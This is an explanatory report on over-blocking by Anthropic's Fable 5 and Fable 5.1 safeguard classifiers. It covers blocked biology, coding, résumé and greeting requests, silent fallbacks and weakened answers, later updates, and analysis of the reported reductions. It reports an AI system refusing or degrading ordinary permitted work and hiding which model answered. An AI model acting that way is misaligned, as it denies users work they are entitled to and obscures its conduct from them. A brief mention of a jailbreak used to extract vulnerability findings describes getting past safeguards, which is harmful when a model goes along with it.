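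The test's write-up emphasizes that the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology. This comparison is weak because there were only 15 questions on each subject. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. The difference in block rates between the life sciences and chemistry, taken together, and all other subjects is much too large to be due to chance.

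Anthropic had deliberately blocked nearly all biology at launch, so harmless questions often set off the safeguards just by being about biology. Anthropic still counted these blocks as false positives, and its August update was meant to allow such questions, including those about interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded on X that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

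### Professional biology

Anthropic usually intended the blocks that working biologists ran into. Even after the August update, it sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Most of the documented cases had no close connection to weapons. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* repeats an example from Fast Company's reporting in which the safeguards blocked work on RNA sequencing data from sheep. Such data show which genes are active in a tissue. Scientists use the same methods to study dangerous organisms, which may be why the classifier blocked the work. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* mentions a botanist whom the safeguards blocked during photosynthesis calculations.

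The launch settings were meant to block both requests. Under the narrower rule that Anthropic described in August, blocking the photosynthesis calculations looks like an error. Whether blocking the sheep data was also an error depends on what the researcher wanted to do with them.

The blocks extended to ordinary software development. In issue 67062 on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code, a user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for "non-research lab management systems". These programs handle a laboratory's administration, but their code is probably full of the names of samples, organisms and tests, which would trigger a classifier that blocks by topic.

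### Routine coding and debugging

Anthropic classes debugging and general administration of computers and networks as benign, so blocks on such work are errors. Before Fable 5's return, Anthropic acknowledged that the new cyber classifier would make more of these errors.

In one case Fable 5 would not scan source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. Programmers who work in C, C++ and Rust seem to have had the most trouble, as did those whose code calls the basic functions of Windows. Words such as "unsafe", "vulnerable" and "hook" in a project's files could be enough to cause a block or a fallback, though all of them have innocent uses. In Rust, "unsafe" is part of the language and marks code where the programmer, not the compiler, has to guarantee that memory is used correctly. A hook is code that runs when some event occurs, and both ordinary programs and spyware contain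 hooks.

The programming language may also have contributed to these blocks. C and C++ give programmers direct control over memory, so many of the most serious exploits target programs written in them. The harmful examples used to train a classifier on exploit development will therefore have included a lot of C and C++ code.

Fallbacks made the model seem less capable after July 1, according to a July rerun of the BridgeBench benchmark. Some users concluded that the model itself had become less capable. They had some reason to suspect this, because developers had complained earlier in the year that quiet changes had made Claude Code worse (Fortune, 2026).

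This explanation is arithmetically plausible. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of a set of tasks, Opus 4.8 solves 60%, and the safeguards send a quarter of the tasks to Opus. If those tasks are no harder than the rest, the combined score is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%, a drop of five points even though Fable 5 itself hasn't changed. To confirm the explanation, a tester has to record which model answered each task and compare only the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself. Even then, the share of fallbacks on a benchmark doesn't show how often they occur in other people's projects.

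### AI safety and machine-learning research

The safeguard against frontier language-model development was hidden at first, so users who suspected it had been applied had no notice to cite. Complaints from the launch were therefore about the policy rather than a particular blocked task. For example, the developer Clay Merritt accused Fable 5 of silently sabotaging its answers.

Cases began to appear once Anthropic decided to show a notice. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong described checking some possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and asking the model to fix it. The safeguards sent the request to Opus 4.8, probably in error. In a system card passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic defended the rule partly by saying that its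 terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Correcting a published proof has little to do with developing a competing model, unless the paper was about training large models. The machine-learning content is a more likely trigger than the mathematics alone, since Fable 5 answered all the mathematics questions in the June test.

Sanfilippo objected to the rule itself, and counted research on language models among the "harmless things" that Anthropic was restricting. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle this objection, because Sanfilippo and Anthropic disagree about which uses are legitimate.

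The safeguards could also block legitimate AI safety research. People who study how models deceive users or resist correction often have to train models and modify their internals, using much the same code as a competing developer. A classifier can't verify a researcher's purpose, just as it can't verify a security tester's contract. The rule didn't name safety research as a target, so blocking it would normally be an error.

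### Greetings, résumés and shopping lists

In GitHub issue 66657, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session". In one session, it switched after the user had typed only "hello!", before the model had opened any files or used any tools. In issue 66587, a developer typed "hi", received a greeting and was then switched from Fable 5 to the fallback model. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* adds that several users reproduced this.

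All of these were plainly errors, but the greeting was probably not what triggered them. Claude Code sends the model standing instructions and the names of any outside tools the user has connected, along with the user's words, and the classifiers process these too. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, took Famulare's report as a sign that such names and instructions can trigger a block. This would explain why Famulare was blocked in nearly every session, since somebody who models diseases for a living may well have tools named after them. The explanation is less certain for the other reports of blocked greetings, because those users may have had quite different setups.

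A user reported in issue 66655 that Fable 5 refused to help edit a résumé for an "Application Security Architect". Such a résumé lists experience with attacks and defenses, which presumably triggered the classifier. Fast Company's examples of blocked requests, as Developments Today repeats them, also include résumé editing, along with a shopping list that has no obvious reason to be blocked.

### What a block cost the user

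On Claude.ai, a user who asked about cancer lost little, because Opus 4.8 can explain the types of cancer well. The LessWrong commenter said they wouldn't have noticed the downgrade without the notification, because the work was still high quality.

False positives disrupted long tasks more than short ones. Anthropic says on a support page that after a fallback the conversation stays with Opus, and that switching back may trigger the block again. This can happen because the material that caused the flag is still in the conversation. A programmer who runs into one false positive in the first ten minutes may therefore have to finish the job with the weaker model, or start a new session and explain everything again.

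Automated work could stop completely. In the June test, when a question about giraffes was blocked, Claude Code returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The message said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy. According to the test's write-up, one such error can halt the whole session when several AI agents work together.

Many users also couldn't be sure which model had answered them. Anthropic had promised a notice for every fallback, but Famulare described the change in Claude Code as a "silent switch". *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers had trouble because Claude Code recorded the switch only as a separate event in its log. Hyrax warned developers who connected their own software that the main field for the model's name didn't reliably show which model had handled a turn, but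 that a less prominent field did.

The safeguards made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. It refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark, and its ranking dropped where testers counted refusals as failures. On another benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Counting refusals as failures makes more sense for a buyer who wants to know what the product will do than for someone who wants to know how capable the underlying model is. David Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety group Palisade Research, told Business Insider that frequent fallbacks could lead the public and policymakers to underestimate what the most powerful models can do, which Kasten considered dangerous.

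### What the complaints can show about frequency

A single well-documented complaint can prove that a type of error exists. Famulare's report also shows that the safeguards could fail almost every time for one account. But complaints can't show how common an error was among all users, because people post about a blocked greeting and not about the hundred that went through. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If only one in a thousand had a harmless request blocked, that would be 18,000 to 30,000 people who could complain.

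The number of articles is no guide either, since several of them repeat the same few cases, such as Unutmaz's post about cancer and the GitHub reports about greetings. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Anthropic asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, but most of those reports are not public. The Register asked Anthropic for a figure on refusals and got no immediate reply.

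The June test avoids the problem of who chooses to complain, but its overall result of 36% is not an estimate of what users experienced, because it depends on the choice of subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%) in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, and none in the other four subjects, so a different mix could have produced almost any total between 0% and 72%. The test also covered only one configuration at one time, and it used short exam questions, whereas most of the complaints from programmers were about work on real code.

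## What did Anthropic change?

Anthropic reduced the number of interventions by permitting some requests that its rules had forbidden and by making the classifiers better at recognizing requests it had always meant to allow. A user who gets an answer instead of a fallback can't tell which change was responsible. The risks differ because attackers can also use anything newly permitted, but they should gain nothing if the classifiers only get better at recognizing harmless work.

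On July 24, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model than Fable 5, and allowed anyone to use it to look for flaws in source code. In early August it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the August biology classifier, the source-code rule from Opus 5 and updated cyber classifiers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make these changes. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

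### The August biology update

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology classifier, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses so that ordinary biology questions would get through. Anthropic says it then asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

The exceptions matter because the classifier's training examples come from the constitution. If the constitution allows questions about blood tests, for example, the classifier learns to let them pass. Experts can point out badly drawn rules, such as one that blocks a detail doctors need because it sounds alarming to a layperson. Anthropic didn't say who the experts were or what they changed.

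Finally, Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests. "Generally" means the classifier may have missed some cases, and the announcement doesn't give a number.

Anthropic launched the new classifier on August 6 in its apps and on its developer platform, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to get it later.

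Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, called the update "a rewrite, not a removal". Anthropic changed which requests it wanted to block and improved the classifier's ability to recognize them. The June classifier stopped a question about giraffes because Anthropic had deliberately built it to block nearly all biology. Letting such questions through required a new rule, but a new rule alone would have been risky, because somebody planning dangerous research can phrase a request like a student's homework. Anthropic could safely permit homework questions only once the classifier had become better at telling the two apart.

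A diagram in the announcement arranges biology requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. At launch, the line between allowed and blocked requests was deep inside the benign area. In August Anthropic moved it most of the way toward the dual-use area, leaving a narrower safety margin of very probably benign requests that are still blocked.

The update let through far more everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and gave healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug development stayed blocked.

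What happened to harmless research is less clear. The August announcement says that Fable 5 still falls back for requests Anthropic considers dual-use, and the help page says this happens for "a large fraction" of them. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September launch post, describes the blocked area more broadly, as anything related to research and development in the life sciences. A botanist's photosynthesis calculations, which are research but hardly dual-use, should pass under the August wording but fall back under the September wording.

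It is also unclear whether the changes announced in August made ordinary chemistry usable. At launch, Anthropic restricted biology and chemistry together, and the safeguards blocked 9 of 15 college chemistry questions in the small June test. The August announcement gives only biological and medical examples of what became usable, and the help page still lists chemistry among the subjects that can cause a fallback.

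Some obviously harmless questions also continued to trigger the classifier. Constantin quotes an observer who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke doesn't show how often this happened, but Anthropic expected some false positives to remain.

Fable 5.1 did not change the biological safeguards further. Anthropic's system card says they are the same as Fable 5's, and the launch post makes clear that this means Fable 5's updated safeguards. The 85% reduction in biology interventions that Axios reported at the September release had therefore reached most Fable 5 users more than three weeks earlier.

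### Looking for flaws in source code

Anthropic's old rule for Fable 5 forbade searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, but nobody can judge whether those models would miss a flaw before finding it. The classifiers also blocked many searches for easier flaws because of the safety margin.

Under the new rule, Fable 5.1 may search for flaws when the user supplies source code, the text that programmers write, but the classifiers should block the search when the user supplies a compiled program. A classifier can usually distinguish the two from the conversation alone, so the change probably also made the classifiers more accurate.

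In defense of the rule, Anthropic first argues that finding flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers. A company that learns of a flaw in its product can repair it for all its customers with one update, while an attacker still has to write an exploit and use it before the update arrives. In its July post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic noted that security professionals have long considered it beneficial to find flaws and report them responsibly, and that the US government agrees in the vast majority of cases. It admitted that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports, or study a repair to find out what was broken, so it blocks the model from writing exploits.

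Whether someone has a program's source code or only the compiled version is a rough clue to who they are. Companies usually sell commercial software in compiled form and keep the source code private, so someone who has the source code is often the developer and can fix the flaws the model finds. Someone who has only the compiled program usually can't. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic added that checking for flaws is a normal part of writing software, so professionals and hobbyists who can do it will release software with fewer new flaws.

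The distinction works badly for open-source software, because an attacker can download a widely used program's code and give it to Fable 5.1 as easily as its maintainers can. For such software, Anthropic has to rely on the general argument that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, which holds only if defenders search early and repair flaws quickly.

The rule also excludes some defenders. A hospital may want to check the software in a medical device, or a business may depend on a program whose maker no longer exists, and neither will have the source code. Independent researchers can't use Fable 5.1 to check closed products either, so companies that keep their code secret face less outside scrutiny. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs but blocks them anyway. Mowshowitz still called the new rule "a key improvement" in *Claude Opus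 5*, a post about that model's system card.

Anthropic's tests suggest another reason for the change, though the company doesn't state it. In the test on open-source software, the models tried to find a flaw and then use it to take control of the program.

| Model, with safeguards off | Attempts that at least crashed the program | Targets where the model took control of the program's execution |
|---|---|---|
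| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

All three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models were much better at exploiting them. Once anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, there was little point in blocking the same search on Fable, because other widely available models would now miss few of the flaws it could find. Anthropic had created this situation itself by releasing Opus 5 with the looser rule.

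The new rule is also hard to reconcile with Fable 5's suspension in June. After Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocked the technique. Just over three weeks later, everyone could use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 source code. If they did, they could now find the same flaws with Fable 5.1 without a jailbreak. It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 still uses any part of the July 1 classifier.

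### Where the permission ends

After Fable 5.1 finds a flaw, it is allowed to repair the flaw and write tests to check the repair. Anthropic explains in its comments on attacks by outside testers that the model is also allowed to produce an input that demonstrates the flaw. It is not allowed to write a working exploit.

In practice, there is no sharp line between these tasks. A file that crashes a program shows that the program has a flaw. With more work, the same flaw may let someone overwrite part of the program's memory, and eventually make the program run any instructions they choose. A programmer who wants to convince a skeptical colleague that a flaw is serious may ask for more than a crash, so the classifiers need a threshold for when a demonstration counts as an exploit.

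Penetration testing also remains blocked, even when the tester has the owner's permission. Anthropic classes taking apart malware as benign, but analysts normally have only the compiled version of the program. The classifiers therefore have to allow one kind of examination of compiled programs while blocking another, and they are likely to make mistakes.

### Secure coding, patching and incident response

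Anthropic already classed most everyday defensive work as benign, so in this area it improved how well the classifiers recognize it. The Fable 5.1 system card says that they now trigger less often on secure coding, fixing known flaws, and incident response. They also trigger less often when users contain an attack, for example by disconnecting an infected computer from the network, or configure defensive systems.

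Anthropic says its revised safeguards policy enabled this improvement but doesn't explain how. One likely reason is that repairing code and searching it for flaws overlap. To fix a flaw properly, the model has to study the surrounding code and check whether the programmer made the same mistake elsewhere. Under the old rule, the classifier had to distinguish this from a forbidden search. Now that Anthropic allows searches of source code, that distinction matters much less.

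This explanation doesn't work as well for incident response. Hugging Face's responders were blocked because they submitted real attack commands, which look dangerous under either rule. To allow this work, a classifier has to recognize from the context that someone is investigating an attack, so Anthropic probably also needed better training examples.

To test the change, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

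The test was easier because it used purely defensive sessions. In real work, a programmer may investigate an attack, reproduce part of it to see how it worked, and then fix the vulnerability. Such mixed sessions are harder to classify, and the grader may have excluded many of them. The results are good evidence that Fable 5.1 interrupts ordinary defensive programming less often, but they don't show how it handles the full range of a security team's work.

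Anthropic still treats cybersecurity as the area with the most false positives. It warns on its help page that users who do routine security work should expect "high fallback rates", although this covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and may be out of date for the newer model. The billing rules on the same page are stronger evidence. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for the request in biology, distillation and language-model development, where it says its false positive rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity.

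The classifiers still check everything the model reads, so a harmless message can cause a fallback if a file, a search result or the model's memory of earlier conversations contains suspicious code.

### A wider safety margin with fewer false positives

In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model is more capable, but expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 produced at launch. These two claims seem to conflict, because a wider margin should increase false positives.

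Both statements can be true if the classifiers have become better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and Anthropic would block requests scoring 50 or more if it wanted no safety margin. The old classifier blocks requests scoring 30 or more, which gives a margin of 20 points. The new one blocks from 20, which widens the margin to 30 points. Using invented numbers, 10,000 harmless requests might score as follows.

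| Score | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 9,000 | 9,850 |
| 20 to 29 | 400 | 50 |
| 30 to 49 | 400 | 60 |
| 50 or more | 200 | 40 |

The old classifier blocks the 600 harmless requests that score 30 or more, while the new one blocks the 150 that score 20 or more. The new margin is wider, but far fewer harmless requests fall into it because the new classifier gives most of them low scores. Lowering the old classifier's threshold to 20 would have blocked 1,000 harmless requests.

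The source-code rule can have a similar effect even if the classifier is no better than before. A request to review code for mistakes used to be close to a forbidden activity, so it easily fell into the margin. The nearest forbidden activity is now writing an exploit, and most code reviews are far from that. This lets Anthropic be more cautious about exploits while interrupting fewer programmers.

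There may also be no contradiction, because the system card doesn't specify what the margin is wider than. In one passage, the remark about the margin directly follows a statement that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more readily than Opus 5's. If Anthropic meant wider than Opus 5's margin, Fable 5.1's margin could still be narrower than Fable 5's. In the executive summary, however, the remark follows a comparison with both Opus 5 and Fable 5.

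If the margin is wider than Fable 5's, all of the improvement came from the new rule and better classifiers. If it is narrower, Anthropic may have achieved part of the improvement by accepting a greater risk of letting harmful requests through. The card doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which comparison Anthropic meant.

Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the improvement came from permitting more and how much from better recognition. The launch post says the safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", and attributes this partly to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. But when Fable 5 blocked a search for a hard-to-find flaw, the block was correct under the rule at the time. Some of the blocks that disappeared were therefore ones Anthropic no longer wanted, which aren't false positives as its system card defines them.

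### Which model answers after a block

At Fable 5's launch, Opus 4.8 took over whenever one of the visible classifiers blocked a request. By August 7, Anthropic had switched the fallback for biology to Opus 5, while blocked cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. The switch made biology blocks less disruptive for users, because Opus 5 is a considerably better model, but it did not prevent any blocks.

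A fallback model has to be generally useful but not dangerous in the area the classifiers cover. Opus 5 would be a poor choice for cybersecurity. With its safeguards off, it wrote a full working exploit in 52.4% of attempts in the Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has its own cyber classifiers. SecurityWeek reports that they block exploit generation, penetration testing and searches of compiled programs, and hand these requests to Opus 4.8, so a blocked request that Fable 5.1 sent to Opus 5 would usually end up with Opus 4.8 anyway.

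Opus 5's biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8, which target a narrow set of weapons questions. A virologist whose question Fable 5.1 blocks can therefore usually get an answer from Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to new and dangerous discoveries.

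The test results support this only in part. On Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, based on additional evidence. If the two are close in ability, blocking a request to Fable 5.1 withholds little from either a biologist or an attacker. The broad biology safeguard is worthwhile only if Fable is clearly better at long projects, which short tests don't measure.

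The table compares the intended treatment of different requests. For Fable 5, the cyber entries follow the list that Anthropic published in July.

| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health questions, school biology | Mostly blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Mostly blocked; Opus 5 answers | Allowed, except for a narrow set of weapons questions |
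| Looking for flaws in source code | Blocked if the flaws are hard to find, and often otherwise; Opus 4.8 answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Looking for flaws in compiled programs | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers |
| Writing exploits, penetration testing | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers |
| Secure coding, patching, incident response | Allowed, but often blocked by mistake; Opus 4.8 answers | Allowed, with fewer mistakes; Opus 4.8 answers after a block | Allowed, with fewer mistakes than Fable 5.1; Opus 4.8 answers after a block |
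| Certain tasks in building frontier language models | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer without notice; within days, Opus 4.8 answers with a notice | Blocked; an Opus model answers | Allowed |
| Distillation | Blocked; Opus 4.8 answers | Blocked; an Opus model answers | Blocked, with no fallback |

The help page now lists a few specific tasks in language-model development, such as building systems for training a model across many computers, designing specialized chips, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips.

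Anthropic tightened its protection against distillation. Developers who opened an account on or after September 1 can no longer edit Claude's earlier replies in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning. Developers with existing accounts can still make these edits for now, and Anthropic expects the change to affect software built by only a small number of customers.

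The remaining blocks probably lower Fable 5.1's performance on some programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights, scored 60.9%. When the safeguards intervened, an Opus model finished the task for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page gives standard errors of up to two points for other Claude models on this test, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

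The same page introduces Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1. When Opus 5.5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 handles those about biology and language-model development. Opus 5 had no broad biology classifier, so a virologist who upgrades from it to Opus 5.5 will run into new blocks.

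## How much did over-blocking fall?

Anthropic reports that cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code fell by about 60% and biology fallbacks by about 85%. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often Fable 5.1 still blocks harmless requests. Anthropic has also described the reductions in more than one way.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the new model responds to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), lists the figures from that launch page: the cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interventions per session, and the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign questions. But in August Anthropic had given 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, including those that were not mistakes.

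Press reports didn't clarify this. MacRumors' headline, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026), mentions false positives, while Axios reported both percentages as falls in interventions.

| Reduction | What fell | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | False positives of the cyber safeguards | "Before" |
| About 60% | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session, on average | The previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
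| About 85% | All biology-related fallbacks, across Anthropic's products | Fable 5 at launch |
| 85% | Biology interventions on benign questions | Not stated |

### Why two figures of 60% can mean different things

Suppose Fable 5's cyber classifiers intervened 100 times. They stopped misuse in 20 cases, searches of source code for flaws in 30, and harmless debugging in 50. Anthropic then permits the 30 searches and trains the classifiers to recognize 30 of the 50 debugging requests as harmless. That leaves 40 interventions, of which 20 stop misuse and 20 are mistakes.

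| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| False positives by the old rule, which forbade the searches | 50 | 20 | −60% |
| False positives by the new rule, which allows them | 80 | 20 | −75% |

All three percentages correctly describe the same change. By the old rule, half of the interventions were mistakes both before and after the change. A programmer in this example is interrupted much less often, but has no more reason than before to think an interruption was justified.

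Anthropic attributed the fall in false positives partly to the new permission, which suggests that it counted the old blocks on source-code searches as errors. If so, only the interventions against misuse were correct. If the number of correct interventions stayed the same, total interventions fell by a smaller percentage than false positives, as in the example (60% and 75%). The two percentages can be equal only if hardly any interventions were correct. Even if the real figures were 55% for interventions and 65% for false positives, at least 85% of Fable 5's cyber interventions in Claude Code would have been false positives (55 ÷ 65).

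That is plausible, since very few programmers are attackers. But Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different traffic, in which case they can't be combined like this.

The figure for Claude Code is also an average. Suppose 100 sessions have 100 interventions in total, and 80 of those occur in the 5 sessions that involve security work. If permitting source-code searches removes 60 of those 80, the average falls by 60%, but the other 95 sessions are interrupted as often as before. Axios worded this more cautiously than most, writing that "some users could see" the reduction.

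People who give Fable 5.1 long tasks will benefit less than the figure suggests, because one intervention can leave them with the weaker model for the rest of the session. Suppose the classifiers wrongly flag one step in 1,000 at random. A task of 1,000 steps then has a 37% chance of finishing without an interruption. If the error rate falls by 60%, that chance rises to 67%, but a third of these tasks still end up with an older model.

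### Which Fable 5 is the baseline?

Fable 5's cyber safeguards became stricter on July 1, when Anthropic added the classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. A 60% reduction from the July level would therefore leave more harmless requests blocked than a 60% reduction from the June level.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the launch classifiers made 100 mistakes a day in June. If the July classifier raised this to 150, a 60% cut would bring it down to 60, which is 40% below June. If the July figure was 200, the same cut would leave 80, only 20% below June. If it was 250, the cut would leave 100, and Fable 5.1 would have as many mistakes a day as Fable 5 had at launch.

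Kelly's Claude Code figure is measured against the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which most naturally means the ones users had in August, after the July change. The system card instead compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch". Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives on that comparison but gives no percentage. Fable 5.1 probably blocks fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did in June, though the reduction may be less than 60%.

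The July classifier seems to have had a large effect on programming. Mercor tested Fable 5 again after its return, and the model solved 54.8% of the tasks on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 percentage points less than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to the new classifier, which sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed, which supports this explanation, because Fable 5 would probably have done worse on those too if the model itself had become weaker.

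Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same benchmark. If Fable 5 solves about 65% of the tasks, sending half of them to Opus would produce a combined score of about 55%, close to what Mercor measured. The July classifier may therefore have affected roughly half of these coding tasks. This crude estimate assumes that the June test had few fallbacks, that the blocked tasks were no harder than the others, and that Opus does as well when it takes over mid-task as when it starts the task itself. If Opus does worse after taking over, fewer fallbacks would explain the same drop.

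Because the effect is that large, the choice of baseline matters a lot. A programmer who first used Fable 5 in August should notice a much bigger improvement than one who remembers it from its first three days.

### The 85% fall in biology

The baseline is clearer for biology. In August, Anthropic compared the new classifier with the one from Fable 5's launch and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% "in our testing" and across its products. This figure covers all such fallbacks, including those on requests that Anthropic wanted to block.

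The 85% fall also implies that at least 85 out of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's present standard, unless the new classifier misses dual-use requests that the old one caught. Anthropic still blocks dual-use research such as virology and toxicology. If these blocks had made up 20% of biology fallbacks at launch, the total couldn't have fallen by more than 80% unless the new classifier let some of them through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so roughly 15% of biology queries presumably still fall back.

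The description on the September launch page is hard to reconcile with this. Suppose that 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch concerned dual-use research and 90 were mistakes. If the total fell by 85%, 15 remain, including the 10 for dual-use research, so mistakes fell from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If instead mistakes fell by 85%, to between 13 and 14, the total fell by about 76%. The two versions agree only if dual-use research was too rare to affect the result much. Anthropic may have had that in mind, or it may have reused the August figure with looser wording. Either way, students and patients who ask ordinary biology questions should have seen at least about 85% fewer fallbacks.

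A virologist should have seen almost no reduction, because most of their work is still in the blocked area. The figure also doesn't show how much anyone else's total number of fallbacks fell. If half of someone's fallbacks concerned biology and half cybersecurity, the August update alone reduced their total by about 43%. For most programmers, the update would have made hardly any difference.

### Tests on security traffic

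Anthropic's system card has two tests that compare how often different models' safeguards block legitimate security work. They are better evidence than the headline percentages in one respect, because Anthropic explains where the requests came from.

For one test, Anthropic sampled a mixture of requests that the simple probes monitoring its traffic had identified as vulnerability discovery. A language model then graded the requests, using an aggregation method that protects users' privacy. Anthropic evaluated searches of source code and searches of compiled programs separately.

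Fable 5.1 blocked a smaller share of source-code searches than Fable 5 did. It also blocked slightly fewer than Opus 5 did at launch, but Anthropic considers that difference within the noise. These results are expected, because Fable 5.1 adopted Opus 5's rule for source code. The test confirms that the classifiers follow the new rule, but it provides little evidence about whether they have become more accurate, since blocking a difficult search was correct under Fable 5's rule.

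The test on defensive coding is more informative here because Anthropic had always meant to allow this work. Fable 5.1 blocked less of it than Fable 5 did, so the classifiers got better at recognizing harmless requests. They are still more cautious than those on the cheaper Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which blocked less than Fable 5.1.

A classifier can have a low block rate because it misses requests it should block. Sonnet 5 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but in the vulnerability test it also missed some searches of compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop. Opus 5 is the more useful comparison because its classifiers block less defensive work than Fable 5.1's and still enforce the same rule for source code and compiled programs.

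Both tests probably miss some kinds of false positives. Anthropic selected security-related traffic, so the samples would contain few greetings, shopping lists or physics simulations. A language model also labeled requests as harmless or not. If that grader and the classifiers both learned Anthropic's policy from similar material, they may share some mistakes. The classifiers could then block a strange-looking but innocent request and the grader could drop it from the test, so the block would never count as an error.

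People also choose their requests to suit the model. The defensive sessions come from users of older models, who may have asked for shorter and simpler tasks than they would give Fable 5.1. A classifier has more chances to make a mistake in a longer task.

### What the benchmarks add

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so the difference between their scores on the same test is roughly how much the safeguards lower Fable 5.1's score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the difference was 5.1 points, or about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score.

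| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Points behind Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 18.9 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 8.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | – |

The benchmark has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and speeding up programs on graphics chips. As paddo points out, none of these fields is cybersecurity, yet Anthropic attributes the gap to interventions by its cyber safeguards. Nearly all of these must have been false positives.

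The gap also gives a rough minimum for the number of interventions. An intervention lowers the score only if Mythos 5.1 would have solved the task and the fallback model doesn't. For the score to fall by 5.1 points, the safeguards therefore had to intervene in at least 5% of the attempts, and probably in quite a few more. That is a lot for tasks that have nothing to do with hacking, even if they are much longer and more technical than most people's requests.

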